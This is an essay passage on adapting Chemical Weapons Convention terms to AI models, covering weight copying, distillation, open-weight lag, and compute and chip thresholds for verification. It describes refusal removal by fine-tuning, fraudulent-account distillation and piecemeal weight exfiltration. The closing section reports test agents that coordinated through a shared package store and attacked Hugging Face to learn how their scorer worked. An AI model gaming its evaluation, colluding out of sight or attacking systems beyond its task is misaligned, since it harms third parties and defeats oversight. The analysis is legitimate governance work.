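If "produce" means making further copies of a finished model, it looks more like manufacturing, since the number of items goes up. The same Mistral model shows how little work this takes. The official file holds about 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each, or 8.4 trillion bits, so a link of ten gigabits per second can send it in 840 seconds, which is 14 minutes. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, also gives the sizes of compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely:

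| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Official, one byte per weight | About 1.05 terabytes | 14 minutes |
| Official, compressed | About 610 gigabytes | 8 minutes |
| Smallest community version | About 298 gigabytes | 4 minutes |

These times assume the link runs at full speed. The full file would take a little over two hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second.

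Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained the model over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, while Spider's Web gives 3,800. Training therefore took about 6,000 times as long as the 14-minute copy, which needs none of those chips.

Franzen also reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October. They appeared two days after that, on 29 October, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Mistral Large 4*, an article on the Austrian site news.at, notes that the company had promised them by the end of the month. Publishing the weights raises questions of transfer, but it also lets anyone with enough disk space copy them, which previously only Mistral and anyone it trusted with the file could do.

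Compression resembles what the Convention calls processing, because it changes the form of an existing model without training a new one. Copying a model unchanged resembles neither processing nor production. It has no counterpart in chemistry, so the drafters had no reason to name it.

A ban on copying would also cover much of the ordinary operation of models. Running a model involves copying its weights into the chips' memory, and a company that serves customers from three data centres will keep a copy of the weights in each. A law could exempt such copies, but that would exempt most copying.

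Copying a model file would do little harm by itself. Ten tonnes of nerve agent can kill more people than one tonne, but a developer with a thousand chips can get no more work out of ten copies of the file than out of one. An extra copy matters mainly when it reaches someone who did not have the model before, and the bans on acquiring and transferring cover that case.

The rule still has a modest use in domestic criminal law. An employee who copies a dangerous model onto a private drive has not yet given it to anyone, and prosecutors might want an offence that is complete at that point. The developer's records could prove the copying. The rule is much weaker between states, because the records belong to the party under suspicion.

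### Generating outputs

Producing could also mean running the model, in which case the forbidden product is its output, such as a working cyberattack. Running a model resembles chemical production more than copying one does, because the output grows with the chips and electricity used, and a large operation occupies a building that an inspector can visit.

The general purpose criterion can also apply to individual outputs, because a developer can refuse one request and answer another. Mistral Large 4 is a good test case because Mistral promotes it for cybersecurity. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use it to look for ways to break into their own applications. If a criminal used it to find the same kind of flaw in a hospital's software, the outputs could be almost identical, and only the criminal's purpose would make one of them a weapon.

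Mistral claims that the model refuses an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity tests. Refusals are a control on output, and they are imperfect even by the company's own figures. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The licence also lets users train the model further, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. The "producer" for an open-weight model would therefore be whoever runs it, and Mistral's refusals would restrict that person only for as long as he or she leaves the refusals in place.

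Production would then take place almost anywhere. The compressed official version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, as Stanciuc reports. Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team ran the model on one Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, presumably in a smaller compressed form, since the 610-gigabyte version would not fit. It generated about 15 tokens, or fragments of text, per second, which is slow for one user but comes to about 1.3 million tokens a day, or close to a million words. An exemption for small producers, like the Convention's for plants below one tonne, would need a very low threshold to avoid exempting a desktop computer whose owner wanted a single piece of attack code.

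Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, adds to Scher and colleagues' case for stopping dangerous models at the training stage. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. To control the running of a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would therefore have to gather even small clusters into places they could monitor, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

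His argument is about models that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. For a model with a narrower danger, such as one that helps with one kind of cyberattack, a government might accept rules that work on large providers but don't reach people running the model on their own computers. Those rules would fall short of the complete coverage that Article I aims for, but they would still slow down people who lack the skill or money to run a model themselves.

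Drafters who mean inference would do better to say so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as separate capacities that need different tools, and notes that the tools for controlling training become less relevant if dangerous systems already exist. A treaty that used "produce" for both training and inference would leave its parties to argue about which kind of control they had accepted. It would also blur the line between producing and using, because a model with network access can write an attack and carry it out in one continuous operation, whereas a shell is made long before anyone fires it.

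### The training cluster as a production plant

Even if the verb "produce" adds little when applied to AI models, the Convention's rules on production facilities might still be worth borrowing. The obvious counterpart of a nerve-agent plant is a large training cluster, a data centre where thousands of chips work on one training run. Both are expensive, stay in one place and are much easier to find than what they make.

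The capacity rule carries over well to AI. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed without knowing what they have been used for, much as the Convention rates a plant by its potential output. The hard part is deciding where to set the limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, about thirty Nvidia H100 chips running for a year could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which their draft bans a training run. Thirty such chips cost roughly a million dollars in 2025. A limit on annual capacity at that level would cover university departments and medium-sized companies, almost none of which would be planning a forbidden run.

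The comparison fails at the duty to destroy production facilities. The Convention can impose this duty because its definition covers equipment with little lawful use. The last stage of a nerve-agent line handles nerve agent, and a country needs very little of that for permitted purposes. A training cluster has no such stage, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions, and later train a translation system. If a law copied the Convention's wording about equipment "used at any time", a single forbidden run would make the cluster permanently subject to destruction, even though it could still do ordinary work.

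Destroying a training cluster would also achieve less than destroying a chemical weapons plant. A state that demolishes its only nerve-agent plant can no longer add to its stock. Demolishing the cluster that trained a dangerous model only prevents the developer from training the next one. The existing weights survive on any disk that holds them, and a few chips elsewhere can run them.

The Convention lets states ask to convert a weapons plant to permitted purposes in exceptional cases, and inspectors can check that the specialised equipment has gone. A cluster needs no physical change to go from forbidden to permitted work. Its operator only has to load a different program and can switch back just as easily, so an inspector has nothing lasting to certify. The nearest equivalent to conversion may be hardware that can run models but cannot train them efficiently. Barnett and colleagues include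 this among their possible measures, but judge that it would take significant effort to put into practice. It also would not stop the cluster from running a dangerous model that already existed.

Chips left running would need continuous monitoring, which a demolished chemical weapons plant does not. Monitors would have to tell training from inference without seeing too much of a company's business, and Barnett warns that a state might subvert the methods or that its rivals might suspect it of doing so. As a last resort, he proposes switching the chips off and letting inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. This is as easy to check as a demolished plant and can be reversed, but it gives up the economic value of every lawful model the chips could have run.

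A chip factory is a better match for the Convention's idea of a plant. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which only dozens of highly advanced factories make. They see no technological obstacle to rival states confirming a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. But a chip factory is one step further from the weapon than anything the Convention closes. The equivalent in chemistry would be to shut the firms that build reaction vessels because some of the vessels might end up in a weapons plant. A moratorium would also leave alone the chips that people already own, which is why Barnett and colleagues say its effect depends on how soon governments adopt it.

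## Otherwise acquire

A state without chemists or a plant could still buy a nerve agent, accept some as a gift, capture a depot or steal from one. Article I(1)(a) therefore adds "otherwise acquire" after "develop" and "produce". "Otherwise" implies that developing and producing are themselves ways of acquiring a weapon, and the phrase covers every other way without listing them. In its analysis, the U.S. government interprets the phrase as a ban on "obtaining chemical weapons through any means".

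The negotiators put the phrase "otherwise acquire" in Article I before they mentioned acquisition in the preamble. A late draft in the United Nations digital library forbids states to "otherwise acquire" chemical weapons, but its preamble names only development, production, stockpiling and use. In the next revision, which the United Nations also keeps, the preamble adds acquisition, retention and transfer. The phrase has since become shorthand for much of the list of prohibited acts. The abstract of Krutzsch, Myjer and Trapp's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Commentary* (2014) describes the treaty as prohibiting any activities "to develop or otherwise acquire" the weapons, and does not mention production.

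### Suppliers as witnesses

Acquiring a chemical weapon normally means getting it from somebody who already has it. A seller can refuse or tip off the authorities, and a depot commander may notice that shells have been stolen. Inspectors who can't reach the buyer may still find the sale in the seller's records. Governments can therefore enforce much of the ban by watching the few suppliers instead of every possible buyer.

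The Convention has separate rules for chemical weapons that a foreign army left behind in a state that did nothing to acquire them. According to the U.S. government, the state that abandoned the weapons and the state where they lie each have a full duty to destroy them, and the abandoning state must provide the money and technical help. Similarly, under Hong Kong's implementing bill, as a Legislative Council brief describes it, anyone who finds an article that he or she believes to be a chemical weapon must notify the customs service. The brief's list of prohibited acts also uses "possession" in place of the Convention's acquiring, stockpiling and retaining.

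"Acquire" suits people who do something to get a weapon, while "possession" also covers people who end up with one without trying. The difference would come up often with AI models, since a file can arrive on a second-hand drive or in a shared folder. A law against possessing dangerous weights would need a defence for unsolicited receipt, which British law already provides for some forbidden material. Requiring finders to notify the authorities would mainly help trace the leak, because a finder can delete a file in a second, whereas customs officers have to take a drum of mustard agent away.

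### Buying and stealing weights

A government might buy the weights of a closed model from a company and run the model on its own computers. "Acquire" applies here much as it does to chemicals, because the seller knows the buyer and the two have a contract. Customers who pay only for remote access do not acquire the weights.

Stealing a model's weights is also a distinct act, whether an intruder or an employee does it, and a court would easily call it acquisition. But the theft is hard for outsiders to discover, because the developer still has its file. The only witnesses are likely to be the developer and whoever runs its computers, and both may prefer not to disclose that their security failed. If a government stole the weights and denied it, the evidence would be in the records of a private company in a rival state, and other states would have to trust those records.

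A ban on acquiring models would therefore need to require developers to guard their weights and report losses. The American executive order with the 10²⁶ reporting threshold partly addressed this. Khlaaf and colleagues quote a passage in it that calls for oversight of who owns and possesses the weights of powerful models, and of the physical and digital measures that protect them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

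Barnett and colleagues count securing model weights among the requirements for most plans to halt dangerous AI, and judge that it would take significant effort to implement. They also list a more ambitious idea, building models that run only on particular hardware, so that a thief could not use stolen weights without it. By their assessment, nobody has a working prototype yet.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill someone else's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training on the answers.

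Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of acquisition by distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, claims that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says that the developers went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

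| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |

These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they rest mostly on records that outsiders can't check. Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations and discussed where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China and argues that distillation undermines them. Still, it gives specific grounds for its attributions. It says that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, that details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that in some cases other companies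 had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Anthropic's account suggests that a model's supplier, like a chemical supplier, can notice an attempt at acquisition. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

No single request would have revealed the campaigns' purpose. They averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a busy programmer, and Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is only a request for careful data analysis. Anthropic says the purpose became clear from tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all directed at one narrow ability. Quantity is rarely evidence of intent in AI, but it is here, as it is under the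 general purpose criterion. Choosing a threshold would be hard, though, since the alleged DeepSeek campaign was less than an eightieth of the size of the MiniMax one.

Whether a distiller has "acquired" anything depends on what the law forbids acquiring. If the law forbids acquiring the weights of a dangerous model, the distiller hasn't done so, because it never receives them. The distiller has bought a large amount of text and used it to develop its own model, so "develop" covers the offence. If the law forbids acquiring a dangerous capability, "acquire" fits, and the ban can apply while the distiller is still collecting answers, before there is a new model to copy. But each answer is harmless by itself, and buying them may violate only the seller's terms of service. A drafter who wanted to cover this stage would do better to name it than to rely on "acquire".

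Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that attacks of this kind make debates about publishing weights futile, because an adversary can replicate a model with only a customer's access. That seems too strong. Anthropic describes the distilled model as less capable than the original, and says that distillation at scale also takes advanced chips. A distiller must also use a supplier's service for weeks or months, during which the supplier can close accounts. Someone who downloads published weights faces none of these limits. Their argument does show that guarding the weights is not enough, and that a company selling access to a dangerous model would have to know who its customers are.

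### Downloading open weights

Downloading a published model is a distinct act that the hosting site could record. But the host has no reason to refuse, since its business is to distribute the file, and a download for a school project looks the same as one for a criminal gang. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on without the host knowing.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the release of open weights cannot be undone. They report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, and that five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Licence terms do little to limit who acquires these models. Meta forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly acquired them anyway.

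Open models are weaker than closed ones, so the most dangerous capabilities stay with a few companies that can be watched, but only until open models catch up.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the top-scoring open model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This threshold is lenient, and the lag grew to six months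 when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

A combined score can't establish when any particular dangerous capability became available. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the gap may be longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their strongest models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers reach open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

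For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

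The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. Unlike a well-protected real network, the simulated ones have no defenders. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled attack whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it didn't try to get the best out of them. The results also don't show whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models of April 2026, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

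Other estimates for cyberattacks fall in or near the same range. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with a short lag, because the closed models had improved so much in the preceding few months.

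For many purposes, the delay is short enough that a person who wants a frontier capability can wait instead of stealing it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance of any model within a year.

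However, the lag depends on some developers publishing their weights, and it would lengthen if they stopped. It might also lengthen if closed developers blocked distillation, since Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic does not estimate how large that part is.

### Prohibiting and preventing

Someone who steals or buys a model's weights acquires them in the Convention's sense. They act on a particular day to get a file that another person controls, and that person may be able to prove it. Once the weights are public, millions of people could acquire them at home without dealing with anybody.

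Whether a state could still meet a treaty duty depends on how the treaty words it. A government can certainly keep its own ministries and laboratories from acquiring a forbidden model. For private people, a state can comply with Article VII of the Convention by passing a criminal law and enforcing it seriously, and one undetected offender does not put it in breach. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence goes further and commits each party to *prevent* forbidden activities within its jurisdiction. No government could honestly promise that for a file already on private disks.

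A ban might still be worth having. Most countries make it a crime to download images of child abuse, which are as easy to copy as model weights, and the police catch only some of the offenders. The law still keeps the images off mainstream sites and gives the police grounds to seize them. A ban on acquiring a dangerous model would probably work similarly on large hosting sites, companies and universities, which have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

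An important weakness in the comparison is that those images have no legitimate use, whereas a dangerous model may also be somebody's programming assistant. People who downloaded the model before the ban did so lawfully, and some may be using it for protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A ban without an exception for protective purposes would have made that defence illegal. A critic in the same article argues that attackers gain more from open models than defenders do, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

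Inspections would add little to enforcing a ban on acquiring model weights. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a challenge procedure under which states have accepted inspections "any time, anywhere" with no right of refusal. The right to enter any building helps when an informant or a satellite image suggests which one to search. Inspectors would have no such lead for a copy of the weights on a portable drive, and finding one copy wouldn't reveal how many others there were.

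A duty to prevent acquisition is realistic only before the weights are published, while they are held by a few developers known to governments. A state therefore has only the months before open models catch up in which to act, and it has to act on the developers of those models as well as on the company that got there first. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review in 2026 examined certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly left out open ones, so a capability that officials had reviewed in a closed model could become available to everyone a few months later in an unreviewed open one.

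## Stockpile, and the missing significant quantity

A state that acquires a single nerve-gas shell breaks Article I, but one shell has little military use. Armies that expect to use chemical weapons build up a reserve in peacetime, because factories can't make agent as fast as artillery can fire it. The Convention does not define "stockpile", and legally the verb adds little to "retain", since keeping a reserve means retaining the weapons in it. Article VI's list of permitted acts omits "stockpile", which suggests that the negotiators associated the verb with arsenals.

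The verb "stockpile" matters here mainly because a stockpile is an amount. Chemical inspection depends on amounts at almost every step, and an AI law that borrowed the verb would have to specify what inspectors should count.

### Tonnes, kilograms and grams

The states that admitted to having chemical weapons declared about 72,000 tonnes of agent in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, notes that inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by August 2024, but thinks it quite likely that some stocks were never declared. Some may still be undiscovered, armed groups may have found others first, and some governments may not have been candid.

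Armies need tonnes of agent because an artillery shell holds a few kilograms, so a tonne fills only a few hundred shells. A murderer needs far less, as in 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of sarin. The Convention's numerical limits mainly constrain armies.

Each state had to give the OPCW the precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory of its weapons within 30 days of joining. After that, it could move them only to a destruction facility. An inspector could compare the inventory with the depot, and a shortfall meant that someone had removed weapons.

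The Convention also sets numerical limits on lawful chemistry. Part VI of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits for Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin and VX, and later parts cover the other two schedules.

| Chemicals | Amount | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Upper limit |
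| Schedule 1, one extra facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Upper limit, with declaration and inspection |
| Schedule 1, other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Upper limit, with declaration and inspection |
| Schedule 1, laboratories for the same purposes | Under 100 g a year each | No declaration or inspection |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | Over 1 kg a year | Declaration |
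| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Over 100 kg a year | Declaration |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Over 1 tonne a year | Declaration |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes a year | Declaration |

The one-tonne national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals covers whatever a country makes, imports or withdraws from old weapons stocks. A country that makes these chemicals for permitted purposes must do most of that production at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Under the annex, inspectors there check that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within a tonne.

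None of these numbers marks the point at which a chemical becomes a weapon. Ten grams of sarin intended for an assassination is a chemical weapon, and a country holding 900 kilograms with no permitted use for it is in breach even though it is under the ceiling. The numbers limit states to what they could plausibly need and help inspectors decide where to look.

Quantity thresholds let the Convention safely ignore small holdings. A hospital laboratory that makes 99 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year reports nothing to the OPCW, and it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne. An equivalent exemption for AI would not work, because a single copy of a dangerous model gives a laboratory the model's full capability.

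### The significant quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no significant quantity, and its inspectors work to the thresholds in the table above. In nuclear inspection, the significant quantity is a single number for the smallest amount of material worth worrying about. It comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert material from civilian reactors and fuel plants to bombs. AI treaty proposals tend to look to nuclear agreements. Scher and colleagues, for example, modelled the preamble of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

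The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope. For uranium below 20 per cent, it is the amount that contains 75 kilograms, because that material needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. These values allow for unavoidable losses in converting and machining the material, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

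Inspectors use the number to set their goals. At a given plant, they must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, either all at once or in many small amounts. The agency calls these abrupt and protracted diversion. A thief who takes 100 grams of plutonium a month needs more than six years to collect 8 kilograms, and over that time the gap between the plant's records and its measured contents should grow.

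How quickly inspectors must notice missing material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

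Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, writes that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kilograms to the 4 that the US Department of Energy uses for its own purposes would require inspections about twice as often, and describes the agency as chronically underfunded. Some critics want a larger cut. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to reduce the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

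So the significant quantity is partly a budget decision. But everyone in the dispute agrees that some amount of plutonium is too small to explode, and disagrees only about where to draw a line above it. The uranium values have also stayed the same since the agency's first glossary in 1980, because the physics of a bomb has not changed.

### Why one file is the whole amount

If a treaty defined a significant quantity of a dangerous model by counting copies of its weights, the threshold would have to be one copy. A second copy adds almost nothing to what its holder can do, and half a copy is close to useless.

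Inspection by sampling can't work if the threshold for a violation is a single file, because the lower the threshold, the more items inspectors have to examine. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates the sample needed for AI chips instead of files. It assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world has 2.5 billion suitable chips, a deliberately high figure. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if it used 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it used 10,000.

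If inspectors examine a random share *f* of all items, and *D* of the items are illicit, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*D*. When *D* is 100,000, they need to examine about 0.0023 per cent of the items for a 90 per cent chance, or about 58,000 out of 2.5 billion. When *D* is 1, as with a single forbidden file, they would need to search 90 per cent of the disks that might hold it for the same chance. Even then, encryption could prevent them from recognising the file.

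Nuclear accounting can also detect a theft without finding the stolen material, because the plant's inventory comes up short. Copying a file removes nothing from the original, so small thefts never add up to a discrepancy.

A quantity rule could be useful in AI if inspectors applied it to the data leaving a building. A thief who can't send a whole model file out unnoticed may send it in pieces, which resembles protracted diversion. The official version of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1.05 terabytes, so stealing it over a year would mean moving about 2.9 gigabytes a day. The smallest compressed version would need only about 0.8 gigabytes a day, less than half an hour of high-definition video. A developer could limit and log the data that leaves the machines holding its weights, and a treaty could require this, but it would protect a model only until the last piece is out.

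Every developer would also exceed the one-copy threshold many times over before it had a finished model to declare. Barnett explains that companies train large models on many chips at once, with each group of chips holding its own copy of the weights, and save many intermediate versions along the way.

### Training computation

A better-known candidate is the computation used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, describes a compute threshold as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, which is close to the IAEA's wording. In both cases, inspectors need to prove only that someone had enough to build the forbidden thing, not that anyone built it. All computation above the threshold then needs checking.

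The resemblance is close for training, and the MIRI draft's limits on training runs already use computation in this way. But a stockpile is something a state still has, whereas computation is used up in training and isn't stored in the model. If one government trained a model and another stole a copy, they would hold identical files, but a rule that measured stockpiles by the computation each had used for training would count the thief's stockpile as zero.

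The threshold also has to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, and Barnett reports estimates as high as sixtyfold. If the significant quantity of plutonium, now 8 kilograms, had to be cut by even a factor of three every year, it would be less than a gram after nine years.

### Chips held

Chips are much more like plutonium than model weights are. They are scarce physical objects made in a few factories, a buyer must get more from someone else, and a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. They can be used to train new models as well as run existing ones.

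The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping a cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, where one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100. A cluster also counts as too large if its chips have more total memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner has networked them to work on something together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in one building would be over the limit.

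Scher and colleagues chose 16 because the limit had to be high enough that ordinary people wouldn't break it by accident, and very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. It also had to be low enough to make a forbidden training run impractical, even if the run were spread over many small clusters. The memory limit is there for the same reason, since distributed training is easier when each site can hold more of the model.

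At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need two years of continuous running to reach the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10²³, its limit for post-training. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so both times might be twice as long. Even so, the cluster limit gives much weaker protection against the post-training that the draft forbids than against the training of a large new model.

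Like the IAEA's conversion times, the calculation estimates how long a holder would need to turn a permitted amount into something forbidden. Its basis is weaker, because the draft's limits are guesses and faster training methods would shorten that time even if no one bought more chips.

The cluster limit differs from the Convention's one-tonne limit in two further ways. The Convention caps a whole country's holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals, however many buildings they are in. The cluster limit applies to each cluster separately, so a country could have a thousand unconnected sets of 16 chips without any site exceeding it. Schedule 1 chemicals are also easier to cap because they have almost no lawful uses, whereas chips have enormous ones. Chips are more like phosgene, which factories make in bulk and must declare under the Convention. The MIRI draft comes close to that approach by letting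 monitored facilities hold large clusters.

Sampling alone would not be enough to enforce such a low number. Inspectors would have to examine about an eighth of the world's chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one illicit cluster of 17 among 2.5 billion, by the formula above. The draft avoids this problem by requiring chips to be gathered into known sites and new ones to be tracked from the factory, so that any large cluster found elsewhere is itself a breach.

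### One file on two chip holdings

A chip limit designed for training is a less useful guide to what somebody can do with a finished model. Suppose two governments each hold the same model file of about 1.05 terabytes, the size of Mistral Large 4. One has 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft allows without monitoring, and the other has 100,000.

The smaller holding has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights fill most of this and leave about 230 gigabytes for the work in progress, so the government can load one copy. The larger holding has room for 6,250 copies. A loaded copy can work on several tasks at once by switching quickly between them. Suppose each copy generates 1,000 tokens a second, split evenly among 50 tasks, so that each task gets 20. These speeds are illustrative, but they don't affect the ratio between the two governments.

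| | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights files needed on disk | 1 | 1 |
| Copies loaded in chip memory | 1 | 6,250 |
| Running instances | 50 | 312,500 |
| Tokens a day | 86 million | 540 billion |

The two governments have the same number of files, but one has more than 6,000 times as many running instances as the other. An inspector who counted only files would report equal stockpiles, though the number of running instances is closer to what a general or a finance ministry would want to know.

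The number of running instances is a poor measure for a treaty, though, because it can change in seconds. A government could run 50 on the day of the inspection and 300,000 the day after. Inspectors would have to measure capacity instead, as the Convention does for chemical plants. Capacity depends on software as well as chips. The smallest compressed version of the same model takes up 298 gigabytes, so the government with 16 H100s could quadruple its stock on this measure, from one copy to four, by downloading a smaller file. The copies would probably be somewhat worse, and there would be little memory left for work in progress.

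Tokens per day is a steadier measure because it counts the total work done, regardless of how many tasks share it. But a token in a school essay counts the same as a token in attack code, and a better model needs fewer tokens to finish the same job. The measure also doesn't help set a threshold, because nobody has established a number of tokens below which a model can't do serious damage.

The example also shows a gap in the 16-chip limit. The limit allows 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored cluster can run one copy of the largest open models, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte. He accepts this, and considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. The draft depends on nobody having trained one. To close the gap, the limit would have to be low enough to cover desktop machines, because four H100s can hold the smallest version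 of Mistral's model and a single Apple computer has run some version of it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is the clearest evidence so far that the number of instances can matter. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model breaks into a piece of software and retrieves a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

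OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running instance meant to work alone on its own exercise. Faults in the test made some exercises impossible, and agents that got stuck on them discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers not obtained in the intended way.

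METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own exercise at risk so that the others could learn from the result. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A person running one instance would not have had this cooperation, and neither would 1,200 copies that each made the same attempt.

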